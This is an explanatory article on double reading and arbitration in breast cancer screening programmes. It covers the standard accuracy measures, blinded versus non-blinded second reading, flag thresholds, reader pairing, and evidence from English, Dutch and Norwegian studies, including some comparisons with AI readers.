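# Double reading and arbitration in breast cancer screening

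## How breast screening works and how its results are measured

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find tumours while they are small and easier to treat. The X-ray image of the breast is called a mammogram. Most organised programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge the same mammogram, with or without seeing each other's decision. If they disagree, a further review called arbitration usually settles the matter. The readers are radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) or, in some services, specially trained radiographers. Researchers have recently tried AI systems as one of the two readers, so "reader" here means any person or AI system that judges a mammogram.

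The argument for screening is that survival depends heavily on the stage of the cancer. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that in the Netherlands 96% of patients with early-stage breast cancer are alive after ten years, while ten-year relative survival is 13% once the cancer has spread outside the breast. Screening also does harm by alarming many healthy women and by finding some cancers that would never have caused trouble, which doctors then treat. Estimates of this overdiagnosis vary widely, but Gommers puts it at up to 10% of the cancers that screening finds.

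### From invitation to diagnosis

The national programme in Wales invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years, either at one of its centres or at a mobile unit near their home. A radiographer presses each breast between two plates to steady and thin the tissue, then takes one image from above and one at an angle from the side. Two views are taken because overlapping tissue in a flat image can hide a lump or look like one.

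The woman goes home after her mammogram, and the readers look at her four images later, usually in a batch. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observed two London services where the median wait for the first human reading was about two days. Each reader compares the new images with her earlier ones, if there are any, and either clears the mammogram or flags it as suspicious.

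The NHS programme requires two human readers for each mammogram. If both clear it, the result is a concordant negative, and the woman gets an all-clear letter without any further reading. If one flags it and the other clears it, the reading is discordant and goes to arbitration by a third reader, a panel or the two readers in discussion. Some programmes also send cases to arbitration that both readers flagged. Arbitration decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests. A case that is not recalled after arbitration is a dismissed case.

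Under England's *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, updated in January 2026, services should offer more than 98% of recalled women a first appointment within three weeks of the mammogram. At the assessment clinic, women have more mammograms, a physical examination and an ultrasound scan, which rule out cancer for about half of them. If concern remains, a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle, and a laboratory checks it for cancer.

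Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026) shows that the programme screened 133,339 women, recalled 4,816 of them, took needle biopsies from 2,351 and found 1,303 cancers. That is about 36 recalls, 18 biopsies and 10 cancers per thousand women screened.

### Why readers miss cancers

Screening typically finds about ten cancers per 1,000 women. English services found 9.0 per 1,000 in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), and the Dutch programme found about 7 per 1,000 in 2024. A reader who examines 100 mammograms in one sitting will therefore typically see one cancer or none.

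Rarity itself seems to make people miss things. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the first reading took place in the clinic and the second in a laboratory where everyone knew it was a test. But the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they had more reason to be careful.

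The signs are also faint. A cancer may appear as a dense mass, a slight distortion of the tissue, a difference between the two breasts or a cluster of tiny white specks of calcium. Harmless tissue can produce all of these. Dense breast tissue, which shows white on the image, can hide a tumour completely. Earlier mammograms help a great deal, because a spot that has not changed in years is less worrying. In Wales, for example, readers and arbitrators recalled 5.0% of women at their first screen and 3.1% of those whom the programme had screened before.

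Readers also differ in accuracy. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists judged the same 200 mammograms. Among the 21 who did this work routinely, individual readers caught 63% to 97% of the cancers and correctly cleared 51% to 85% of the healthy women. The spread is hard to dismiss, though the exact figures don't carry over to a real programme because the test set contained far more cancer.

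A reader's performance also changes over the course of a session. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million Norwegian readings and found that both correct flags and false alarms became rarer further into a batch. Other studies have found fewer false alarms without more missed cancers. One explanation is tiredness. Another is that readers become less likely to call a mammogram suspicious after a long run of normal ones.

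That second explanation is about the reader's threshold, the level of suspicion above which they flag a mammogram. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women's mammograms. A human reader's threshold is a matter of habit and drifts over time. An AI reader gives each mammogram a score, and somebody has to choose the score that serves as its threshold, also known as its operating point.

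### Where double reading came from

If readers overlook different things, a second reader should catch some of what the first missed. Screening programmes adopted double reading for that reason. They added arbitration because recalling every woman flagged by either reader would bring in too many healthy women.

National programmes began in the late 1980s, and they disagreed on whether the second reading was worth its cost. The US National Cancer Institute's *Policies on Number of Views and Double-Reading for Population-Based Mammography Screening Programs* lists practice in 21 countries in 1995. Thirteen routinely used double reading, including Sweden, the Netherlands, Finland and Australia. The United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland, Spain and the United States did not.

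Britain has since changed its practice, and most of Europe now double-reads. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) recommend double reading, but only conditionally. Most of the studies behind the recommendation, some from the 1990s, used X-ray film, which digital images have replaced. Many programmes were already double-reading routinely when digital mammography arrived, so there was little single reading left for comparison.

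The main contrast is the United States, which has no national programme that invites women for screening. Women there go on their own initiative or on a doctor's advice, and one radiologist reads the images. About 10% of American women screened are recalled, compared with 2.3% in the Netherlands in 2024. Double reading does not account for all of that gap, which Gommers attributes partly to other differences in practice and to American radiologists' fear of legal trouble over a missed cancer.

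### The measures, on an invented cohort of 10,000 women

The following cohort is invented, but its proportions are close to those in Kelly and colleagues' study of five British screening services, which included 115,973 women in its final analysis.

A programme screens 10,000 women once and invites them again after three years. Both readers flag 280 mammograms, and those women go straight to recall. The readers disagree on 340. After arbitration, 120 of these women are recalled and 220 are not. Both readers clear the remaining 9,380. The programme therefore recalls 400 women, and tests show that 80 of them have cancer, which are the screen-detected cancers.

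Over the next three years, 30 of the women who were not recalled find a lump or develop some other symptom, and doctors diagnose breast cancer. These are interval cancers: they come to light after a screen that did not detect them and before the next one is due. At the next screening visit the programme finds cancer in 70 more women from the original group. These are next-round cancers. (To keep the sums simple, none of the later cancers occurs in a woman who had a false alarm the first time.)

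With the interval cancers counted and the next-round cancers left out, the usual measures come out like this:

| Measure | Definition | In the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Recalled women as a share of women screened | 400 / 10,000 = 4.0% |
| Cancer detection rate | Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women screened | 80 / 10,000 = 8.0 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 80 / 400 = 20% |
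| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the programme recalled | 80 / 110 = 72.7% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall | 9,570 / 9,890 = 96.8% |

A programme can calculate the first three measures within months, but it can calculate sensitivity and specificity only after interval cancers have been counted. All five measures can also be applied to a single reader, with flags counted in place of recalls. In research papers, a reader's "recall rate" is often the share of mammograms that the reader flagged, including those later cleared at arbitration.

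Specificity is the easiest measure to misread, because a small fall can mean many more recalls. In this cohort, a fall of one percentage point means that 99 more healthy women are recalled on top of the existing 320, an increase of almost a third. The cancer detection rate can also mislead, because an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as a dangerous one.

Researchers who compare a new way of reading with the old one often test only whether the new way is non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they fixed beforehand. They calculate the difference between the two methods and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that would fit the data. The new method counts as non-inferior if even the unfavourable end of that range is within the margin.

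Suppose a new arrangement reads the same 10,000 mammograms. It misses 6 of the 80 cancers that the old one found, but catches 4 of the 30 that the old one missed. It finds 78 cancers in total, so its sensitivity is 1.8 points lower, with a confidence interval from 7.4 points lower to 3.8 points higher. If the non-inferiority margin is five points, the new arrangement fails the test because the study is too small to rule out a larger loss. If the study had 100,000 women and every count were ten times larger, the interval would narrow to between 3.6 points lower and just under zero, and the new arrangement would pass. But the whole interval would be below zero, which indicates that the new arrangement is less sensitive, and 20 fewer women would get an early diagnosis. "Non-inferior" means that any loss is smaller than a chosen limit, so the limit deserves as much attention as the result.

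When Kelly and colleagues compared Google's mammography AI with the first human reader, they allowed a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the invented cohort, a five-point drop in sensitivity would mean five or six more missed cancers, and a five-point drop in specificity would mean about 495 more false alarms, more than doubling the number. The AI's specificity was well within the margin, at 94.3% compared with the first reader's 95.2%, but even with this small difference, the AI flagged 6.5% of women while the first reader flagged 5.5%.

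### How follow-up changes sensitivity

The sensitivity of 72.7% in the table depends on which cancers are counted. Suppose that 5 of the 30 interval cancers appear in the first year, 11 in the second and 14 in the third, which is within the limits that the English standards set for each year. The programme's performance is the same in every row below, and the rows differ only in which cancers are counted.

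| Cancers counted | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected only | 80 | 100% | 96.8% |
| With interval cancers up to 12 months | 85 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| With interval cancers up to 24 months | 96 | 83.3% | 96.8% |
| With interval cancers up to 36 months | 110 | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| With next-round cancers as well | 180 | 44.4% | 96.7% |

The 100% in the top row is uninformative because that row counts only the cancers the programme found. Specificity hardly changes, because adding or removing a few dozen women makes little difference among nearly 10,000.

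The same thing happens in real data. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, followed 249,402 Danish screening examinations. With two years of follow-up, the first reader's sensitivity was 63.5%. When they also counted cancers found at the next screening round and those diagnosed up to seven years later, sensitivity for the same decisions was 31.5%. Specificity was 97.7% with both counts.

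Two sensitivities are comparable only if they cover the same follow-up period, and a sensitivity reported without that period is close to meaningless. In the British study, Google's AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% when only screen-detected cancers were counted, and 54.1% when interval and next-round cancers were included. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% on that longer count, about ten points below the AI. Comparing the reader's 43.7% with the AI's 91.3%, as someone might if the figures came from different papers, would make the AI look twice as good. The European guidelines had to pool three studies that had followed women for one, two and three years, and rated the certainty of the evidence lower partly for that reason.

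None of the rows gives the true figure. Some next-round cancers and some interval cancers did not exist on the day of the first mammogram, so counting them all as misses overstates the number missed. Leaving out the next-round cancers understates it, because some of them were already visible on that mammogram.

Only recalled women get the tests that could prove cancer. The 9,380 women whom both readers cleared and the 220 whose cases arbitration dismissed do not have biopsies, so a missed cancer stays unknown until it causes symptoms or turns up at a later screen. Researchers call this verification bias, and it distorts comparisons between AI and human readers in studies that use old mammograms. If the AI flags a woman whom the programme did not recall, the flag counts as a false alarm unless a cancer appears during follow-up, while every screen-detected cancer in the data is one that the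 human readers and arbitrators found. Kühl and colleagues warn that this may favour the human readers, and they included cancers found later partly to correct for it.

A programme with a three-year screening interval that changes its reading arrangements will see the effect on recalls within weeks, but it will have to wait three years for a full count of interval cancers. If it screens 10,000 women a year, each year's count will be about 30, too few to tell a real change from chance. The English standards therefore advise services to pool several years of interval cancers before drawing conclusions.

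## Setting up the two readings and the rule for disagreement

A service that reads every mammogram twice has to decide who reads, whether the second reader sees the first reader's decision, how suspicious a mammogram must look to be flagged, which flagged mammograms go to arbitration, and who arbitrates. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules in Sweden, England and Norway. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules in a region of the southern Netherlands.

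| Programme | What counts as a flag | If both readers flag | If only one flags | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A score of 2 or more out of 5 | Consensus meeting | Consensus meeting | 3.2% (2024) |
| Sweden (Stockholm, 2008–15) | Reader wants further tests | Consensus meeting | Consensus meeting or third reader | 1.8% |
| England (2012–14) | Reader wants further tests | Recall at most centres, arbitration at some | Third reader or group | 4.1% |
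| Southern Netherlands (2013–15) | Reader wants more images or suspects cancer | Recall | Recall | 3.6% |

The programmes also differ in the women's ages and in the time between screens, which is 18 to 24 months in Sweden and three years in England, so their recall rates cannot be used to rank the rules.

### Who reads, and with whom

In Norway all readers are radiologists, while England also uses breast clinicians and trained radiographers. According to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), promoting radiographers gave the programme enough staff to double-read every mammogram and to raise the upper age limit from 64 to 70. Under the NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers train at an approved centre, take part in external test schemes and audit their own work. Their annual appraisal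 covers their recall rate, cancer detection rate and positive predictive value.

English readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The 13 radiologists in the Dutch region each read at least 10,000, while the median in Norway from 1996 to 2016 was 4,492, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*. A minimum makes sense because cancer is rare. A reader who examines 5,000 mammograms sees about 50 cancers, but one who examines 1,000 sees about ten, which is too few to tell whether missed cancers are due to poor skill or bad luck.

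In the Dutch region, the radiographers who take the images also note whether they would recall the woman, although they are not official readers. If a radiographer would recall a woman whom both radiologists cleared, a supervising radiologist looks at the mammogram again. Among 99,013 screens, this led to 22 extra recalls and the detection of six extra cancers.

Most programmes pair readers more or less at random. NHS quality assurance guidelines recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, and readers who recall few women with readers who recall many. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* that this is hard to organise in a busy unit. Simulations by Gommers and colleagues support the opposite approach, at least for false alarms.

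Pairing readers who flag mammograms at similar rates can reduce the number of healthy women a team flags, because their flags overlap more on average. Suppose two readers would each flag 60% of a set of borderline mammograms from healthy women, two others would each flag 20%, and all four judge independently. If the two frequent flaggers work together, between them they flag 84% of the set. The other pair flags 36%, so the average is 60%. If each frequent flagger works with an infrequent one, both pairs flag 68%.

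Gommers and colleagues fitted a model to real readings in three countries and simulated 1.46 million examinations for each country. Pairing readers with similar false alarm rates reduced the number of healthy women flagged by at least one reader by 5.2% in Sweden, 4.1% in England and 2.9% in Norway, with no significant change in cancers flagged. However, pairing English readers with similar sensitivity lowered the share of cancers flagged by at least one reader from 85.4% to 81.2%, because the two readers more often flagged the same cancers.

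The model did not include arbitration, which would have dismissed many of the extra false alarms, so the saving is mainly in arbitration work. Pairing similar readers also makes a woman's result depend more on which pair reads her mammogram. A few per cent less arbitration hardly justifies reorganising a rota by hand, though it might be worthwhile if software already assigns the batches. It seems more important to avoid pairing two readers with low sensitivity.

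### Whether the second reader sees the first decision

In blinded reading, the second reader cannot see what the first decided. The English software hides the first reader's opinion by showing "Entered" in its place, but the second reader can switch this setting off. In Scotland, the first reader's opinion is also hidden at the start, and the second reader can choose to see it.

A region in the southern Netherlands alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded double reading from 2009 to 2011, and recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Among 84,927 screens, split about equally between the methods, the readers had disagreed on 57.2% of recalls with blinded reading (830 of 1,452) and 29.1% with non-blinded reading (346 of 1,188). These disagreements made up about 1.9% and 0.8% of all mammograms read by each method.

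The number of women flagged by both readers rose from 622 to 842 when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Some second readers probably agreed with flags they would not have raised themselves, since the mammograms are unlikely to have been so much clearer in those months.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found a weaker form of the same tendency in 1.1 million English screens. When the first reader had flagged a mammogram, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they were blinded and 33.0% if they could see the flag. When the first reader had cleared the mammogram, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

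Readers can disagree less often without making fewer errors. Suppose the first reader flags a harmless shadow. If the second reader doesn't know this, they may well clear it, and the case goes to arbitration, where somebody can correct the mistake. If the second reader sees the flag and defers to it, both readers agree on the false alarm, and most English services then recall the woman without arbitration. A second reader can also miss a cancer that the first overlooked, by trusting the clearance and looking less carefully. Radiologists call copying a colleague's mistake in this way alliterative error.

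Quinn and colleagues analysed English data from 401,682 women, collected under blinded reading. They counted cancers diagnosed at the screen, before the next one or at the next one. Among women who had been screened before, the second reader cleared 48% of the mammograms that the first reader had flagged in healthy women, but only 8% of those flagged in women with cancer. This difference is probably a little exaggerated, since a flag from both readers leads to the tests that find cancer. Even so, disagreement between readers helps separate correct flags from false ones quite well, and some of that information is lost when the second reader follows the first.

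Recall was higher with blinded reading in the Dutch region (3.4% against 2.8%) but lower in England (3.96% against 4.16%). Blinded reading also had higher sensitivity with two years of follow-up in the Dutch region (83.2% against 76.0%), while cancer detection in England was about the same with either method. The rule for disagreements explains much of the difference in recall. In the Dutch region, an extra disagreement meant an extra recall, while in England it meant an extra arbitration, which often ended in dismissal.

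The English comparison was not randomised. First readers also flagged fewer women in the blinded group, which blinding the second reader cannot have caused. But Cooper and colleagues found lower recall with blinding even within the six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are unlikely to fully explain the lower recall.

Second readers also defer more to some first readers than to others. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 Scottish screens and found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more years of experience than they did, and less often with those who had fewer. Pairs that agreed more did not have significantly different recall or cancer detection rates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study covered 11 readers at one centre, did not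 count interval cancers and could not establish which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

The arguments for letting the second reader see the first reader's decision are that it saves work and helps train new readers. De Vries and colleagues calculated from the differences between Scottish pairs that a pair with high agreement would send 36 fewer cases per thousand to arbitration than a pair with low agreement. They also suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers. A service could get most of the training benefit by showing these readers the first decision after they have recorded their own.

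The European Commission panel urged blinding only for research, although earlier European guidance had recommended it in general. Blinding seems fairly well justified for a service that arbitrates disagreements. It adds some arbitration time, but without it the second reading is not fully independent of the first.

### How much suspicion counts as a flag

Norwegian radiologists give each breast a score: 1 for normal, 2 for probably benign, 3 for intermediate suspicion, 4 for probably malignant and 5 for high suspicion of malignancy. If either radiologist gives a 2 or higher, the case goes to a consensus meeting. A flag in Norway can therefore mean that the reader thinks the finding is probably harmless but wants a colleague to look at it.

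That low threshold leads to a lot of discussion. In 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, 7.2% of Norwegian examinations went to consensus and 3.2% of women were recalled, so the meetings dismissed more than half of these cases. In the data used by Gommers and colleagues, which cover earlier years, Norwegian pairs disagreed on 5.6% of mammograms, compared with 3.0% in England and 2.3% in Sweden. These figures are weak evidence about which country's readers are better, because Norwegian readers flag a mammogram at a lower level of suspicion.

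This lets faint signs get a second look without an automatic recall, but only if the programme also arbitrates the cases that both readers flagged. Otherwise, two readers who both thought a finding was probably benign would send the woman for further tests.

The Dutch region used an international scale called BI-RADS. A score of 1 or 2 clears the mammogram, 4 or 5 means suspicion of cancer, and 0 means that the reader cannot decide without more images. Scores of 0, 4 and 5 all led to recall, but a 0 was much weaker evidence of cancer. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* reports that scores of 0 accounted for about a third of recalls, and that only about 7% of those recalls turned out to be cancer.

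A graded score is useful even where the rule needs only a yes or no. The arbitrator can see how worried each reader was, and the service can use its recorded scores to work out what would have happened under a stricter or looser threshold.

### Which flags go to arbitration

The simplest rule is to recall every woman whom either reader flags. The Dutch region used this rule, and a third radiologist later reviewed the discordant cases from the blinding comparison to estimate what arbitration would have changed.

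| Reading | Discordant cases | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | All recalled | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Blinded | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Not blinded | All recalled | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Not blinded | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% | 27.5% |

With blinded reading, arbitration would have spared about 12 women per thousand a recall and lost 0.7 cancers per thousand, or one cancer for every 17 recalls avoided. The fall in sensitivity was statistically significant but the fall in the detection rate was not, although both came from the same 30 or so cancers. The test on the detection rate has to allow for chance variation in how many women have cancer, while the test on sensitivity includes only women who do. The loss should be taken seriously, because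 arbitration of flagged cases can only remove recalls, so it cannot detect additional cancers. However, the third radiologist was judging old images and might have been more cautious with a real patient.

The middle two rows of the table are the most useful for designing a service. Blinded reading with arbitration had the same sensitivity as non-blinded reading without it, but recalled fewer women (2.2% rather than 2.8%). A programme that arbitrates does better to start from two independent readings.

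Whether a programme should arbitrate depends on how often its readers flag women for recall. The Dutch region could recall women on a single reader's flag because its recall rate stayed at 3.4%. In the English data from Quinn and colleagues, at least one reader flagged 6.7% of women, and arbitration reduced recall to 4.0%. Among women at their first screen, recall on a single flag would have brought back 12.4% instead of 7.5%.

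A programme can also arbitrate only the weakest recalls. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, a third radiologist reviewed the cases in which just one reader gave a BI-RADS 0. This lowered the recall rate without significantly lowering cancer detection or sensitivity. It is therefore an attractive compromise for a programme that already uses a graded scale.

English services differ on what to do when both readers flag a woman's mammograms. Most recalled such women directly in 2012–14, but Cooper and colleagues report that some centres arbitrated these cases too, to bring down high recall rates. Local services can still choose. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, updated in August 2025, requires a service that reads mammograms for another to first agree with it on a method, "such as arbitrate if abnormal or recall if abnormal".

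The case for direct recall is that two independent flags are strong evidence of cancer. Among previously screened women in the data from Quinn and colleagues, 34% of those whom both readers flagged had cancer by the next screen, compared with 6% of those whom only one reader flagged. If the agreed cases went to arbitration, the arbitrator could dismiss many real cancers. The workload would also grow, from 340 arbitrations to 620 in the invented cohort of 10,000 women.

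The case for arbitrating every flag is stronger for women at their first screen, who have no earlier images for comparison. Only 13% of those whom both readers flagged had cancer, so there are many more false alarms to remove, if an arbitrator can recognise them. The case is also stronger where second readers can see the first reader's decision, because agreement is then weaker evidence of cancer, and direct recall lets through false alarms that the second reader copied. The European Commission panel found no published articles on holding consensus meetings about agreed flags, so a service that adopts this rule should count the cancers that arbitration dismisses.

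### Who decides, and what they need to know

Cooper and colleagues took their data from a trial that included 46 English centres. Thirteen of these centres left arbitration to a third reader, and 33 used a group of two or more. Norwegian consensus meetings include at least two radiologists, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*.

In *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017) examined 26 studies and found no evidence for the common assumption that a panel misses fewer cancers than one arbitrator. The comparisons they found gave conflicting results. In an experiment with test cases, groups referred more women than single arbitrators did, while older British screening data showed lower recall with consensus and higher cancer detection with arbitration. The European Commission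 panel also saw no difference in accuracy between the methods, though it had few studies to go on.

A single arbitrator can work through cases whenever there is time, but one person's habits then shape every disputed decision. A panel teaches its less experienced members and spreads the responsibility, but it takes several people away from reading, and a dominant member can sway the others. One team in the review by Hackney and colleagues avoided that influence by taking the majority of the readers' independent judgements without discussion.

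Having the original two readers discuss a disagreement costs the least, and they can show each other what they saw. But they often still disagree afterwards. In one Dutch arrangement, discussion settled 45% of disagreements and a panel decided the other 55%.

Any group needs a written rule for cases where its members disagree, and that rule may matter more than the size of the group. The Dutch panel recalled a woman if even one member wanted to. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes another Dutch arrangement, in which the original two readers discussed the case and recalled the woman if either still wanted to. A majority rule would recall fewer women from the same discussions but dismiss more of the cancers that only one person had recognised.

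Arbitration calls for somewhat different skills from first reading. An arbitrator sees only cases that somebody has already flagged, and the main task is to recognise the harmless ones without dismissing a cancer. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), since withdrawn, set out the following requirements:

- more than 5,000 mammograms a year, including 4,000 screening mammograms and 1,500 first readings
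- more than two years' experience in breast screening, or full training and a comparable reading volume for a new consultant radiologist
- regular work in assessment clinics, including decisions about patients
- attendance at the meetings where specialists discuss screening cases, on average twice a month
- regular audit of personal and team results, including interval cancers

The director of screening had to approve each arbitrator and review the results every year. The guidance also opened the role to radiographers. Until then, only a doctor could arbitrate alone or lead a panel. The document has lapsed, but its emphasis on clinic work still seems right, because arbitrators learn in the clinic which suspicious shadows are not cancer.

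In Scotland, the arbitrator sees the mammograms and both readers' assessments. The assessments help the arbitrator identify the area that caused the disagreement, but they also bring back the risk of deference, this time to the more senior reader. A service could reduce that risk by showing the assessments and marked areas without the readers' names.

Arbitrators also need the woman's earlier mammograms, which can be missing when another service does the reading. Under the NHS rules for remote reading, a reader who needs old images that exist only on film gives no opinion, and the woman's own service reads the case instead. The rules recommend marking the suspicious area on the digital image, and require the remote service to send back a record of every arbitrated case, including those it dismissed. If a woman whose case was dismissed later develops cancer, her own service can check whether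 the cancer is where the first or second reader marked.

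## What the second reading and arbitration add

In double reading, the second reader flags some mammograms that the first reader cleared, which finds more cancers but also adds false alarms. Arbitration then cancels some recalls, most of them false alarms but perhaps a few cancers. A service that knows only its final recall and detection rates can't tell how much each step contributed or which one needs fixing.

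### Results from 33 English centres

In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) examined the two steps separately, using a year of routine records on 805,206 women. The first reader flagged 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.19%. After arbitration of the disagreements, the centres recalled 4.08%. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) in women whom only the second reader had flagged.

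| Per 1,000 women | Recall if the first reader flags | Recall if either reader flags | Recall after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 47.6 | 61.9 | 40.8 |
| Cancers found | at least 8.0 | at least 8.8 | 8.8 |
| False alarms | up to 39.6 | up to 53.2 | 32.1 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | at least 17% | at least 14% | 21% |

Only the last column describes what the centres did. The other two are reconstructed from the readers' recorded decisions, and they can't include cancers in women who weren't recalled after arbitration, because those women had no further tests.

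Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have added about 14 recalls and detected 0.8 more cancers per thousand women than relying on the first reader alone. Arbitration removed 21 recalls per thousand, more than the second reader had added, because it also dismissed many of the first reader's flags. Overall, double reading with arbitration detected 0.8 more cancers and led to about 7 fewer recalls per thousand women than the first reader's decisions alone.

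These two gains take very different amounts of work. Recalls fall because of a second look at the 6% of mammograms that at least one reader flagged. The extra cancers come from rereading the 95% that the first reader cleared. That meant rereading about 767,000 mammograms to find 627 cancers, or roughly 1,220 per cancer. The European Commission panel puts the average time to read and report a digital screening mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds. At that speed, each extra cancer takes 11 to 16 hours of reading, plus arbitration. A service short of readers could still reduce recalls by having a colleague check only the mammograms the first reader flagged, but it would not detect the extra cancers.

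### How many cancers the second reader adds

Data from the southern Dutch region measure the second reader's contribution directly, because second readers there were blinded and the region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Among 99,013 screens, Coolen and colleagues found that the second reader added 612 recalls and 82 cancers. This raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per thousand, with six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer. In England, there would have been up to 17 false alarms per extra cancer without arbitration, which helps explain why the Dutch region could do without arbitration. The additional Dutch recalls were also somewhat less burdensome, since 69% of the women needed only further imaging, compared with 59% of those whom the first reader had flagged.

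*Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 screenings in Norway. The radiologists disagreed on 5.3% of them, and the screenings they disagreed on included 1,326 of the 5,611 cancers found (23.6%). The first reader had flagged the cancer in some of these cases, so the second reader added less than 23.6%. If each reader caught about half of these cancers, the second reading added roughly 12% of all the cancers found, about the same as in the Dutch region (11.7%) and a little more than in England.

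The size of the gain also depends on who reads second. In the English data from Quinn and colleagues, 3,931 women flagged by at least one reader were diagnosed with cancer by the next screen. The second reader alone had flagged 418 of them and the first reader alone 262, even though second readers flagged fewer mammograms overall. The most likely explanation is that the more skilled readers tended to read second. If so, part of the apparent gain from a second reading comes from the second reader's greater skill.

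An older Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, had a similar result. Two of its eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. The European Commission panel also noted that double reading helps more when readers are less experienced. A service with a few excellent readers could therefore gain a good deal by spreading them across as many pairs as possible.

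Not every study has found a gain. Coolen and colleagues discuss Spanish research in which double reading did not significantly increase detection and was judged not cost-effective. They attribute the difference from their own results largely to programme design, and partly to their larger number of screens. Cost seems a weak objection in the Netherlands, where a screening examination cost €66 in 2014 and less than a tenth of that went on the radiologists. A shortage of readers is a more serious problem, since money alone doesn't solve it quickly.

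### What arbitration removes and what it loses

*Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) reports a prospective study of arbitration. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 65,779 women. They agreed to recall 498, agreed to clear 64,949 and disagreed on 332. After discussion, they still disagreed on 183, which a panel of three radiologists then reviewed. One panel member's vote was enough for a recall.

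The panel recalled 89 women, of whom 20 (22%) had cancer. It dismissed the other 94, and at the next screen, two years later, three of them had cancer at the spot the readers had disagreed about. So the panel was fairly good at telling cancers from false alarms. But the programme's recall rates were so low that it had little to gain from the panel. Recalling all 183 women would have raised the recall rate only from 0.8% to 0.9% among women screened before, and from 1.5% to 1.7% among those at their first screen.

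The English and Norwegian data allow similar estimates. In the English data from Quinn and colleagues, at least one reader flagged 26,929 women and the centres recalled 15,979. About 390 of the flagged women had a cancer that was found only after the screening episode. In Norway, consensus meetings considered 76,375 screenings and dismissed 40,312, after which 117 interval cancers appeared.

| Setting | Recalls avoided | Later cancers | Recalls avoided per later cancer | Later cancers counted |
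|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel | 94 | 3 | 31 | Found at the next screen |
| England, blinded second readers | 10,950 | about 390 | 28 | Interval and next-round |
| Norway | 40,312 | 117 | 345 | Interval only |

Norway's much better ratio does not mean that its meetings were ten times more accurate. Norwegian readers flag mammograms at a low threshold, so many of the dismissed cases were never very suspicious, and the Norwegian count leaves out next-round cancers. The English figure probably exaggerates the loss, because it includes tumours that arose after the screen and cancers in women who were recalled but wrongly reassured at the clinic. But it may also leave out some cancers, because about 10% of the English women had no record of a next screen.

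The Dutch blinding comparison gave a worse ratio, with one cancer dismissed for every 17 recalls avoided. It is the best guide to how many cancers were present among the dismissed cases because all of those women had actually been recalled and tested, although the arbitrator was judging old images. A service planning to arbitrate should probably expect to miss one cancer for every 20 or 30 recalls avoided, unless its readers flag cases as readily as Norway's do.

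Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many recalls there are to remove. In the Dutch study *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, discussion between the two readers avoided only 25 of 1,473 recalls across 106,093 screens and missed one cancer. In England, arbitration avoided recall for a third of the women whom either reader had flagged. Double reading with arbitration can therefore lead to more recalls than single reading, as in the Dutch study, or fewer, as in England.

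### The first reader as a stand-in for single reading

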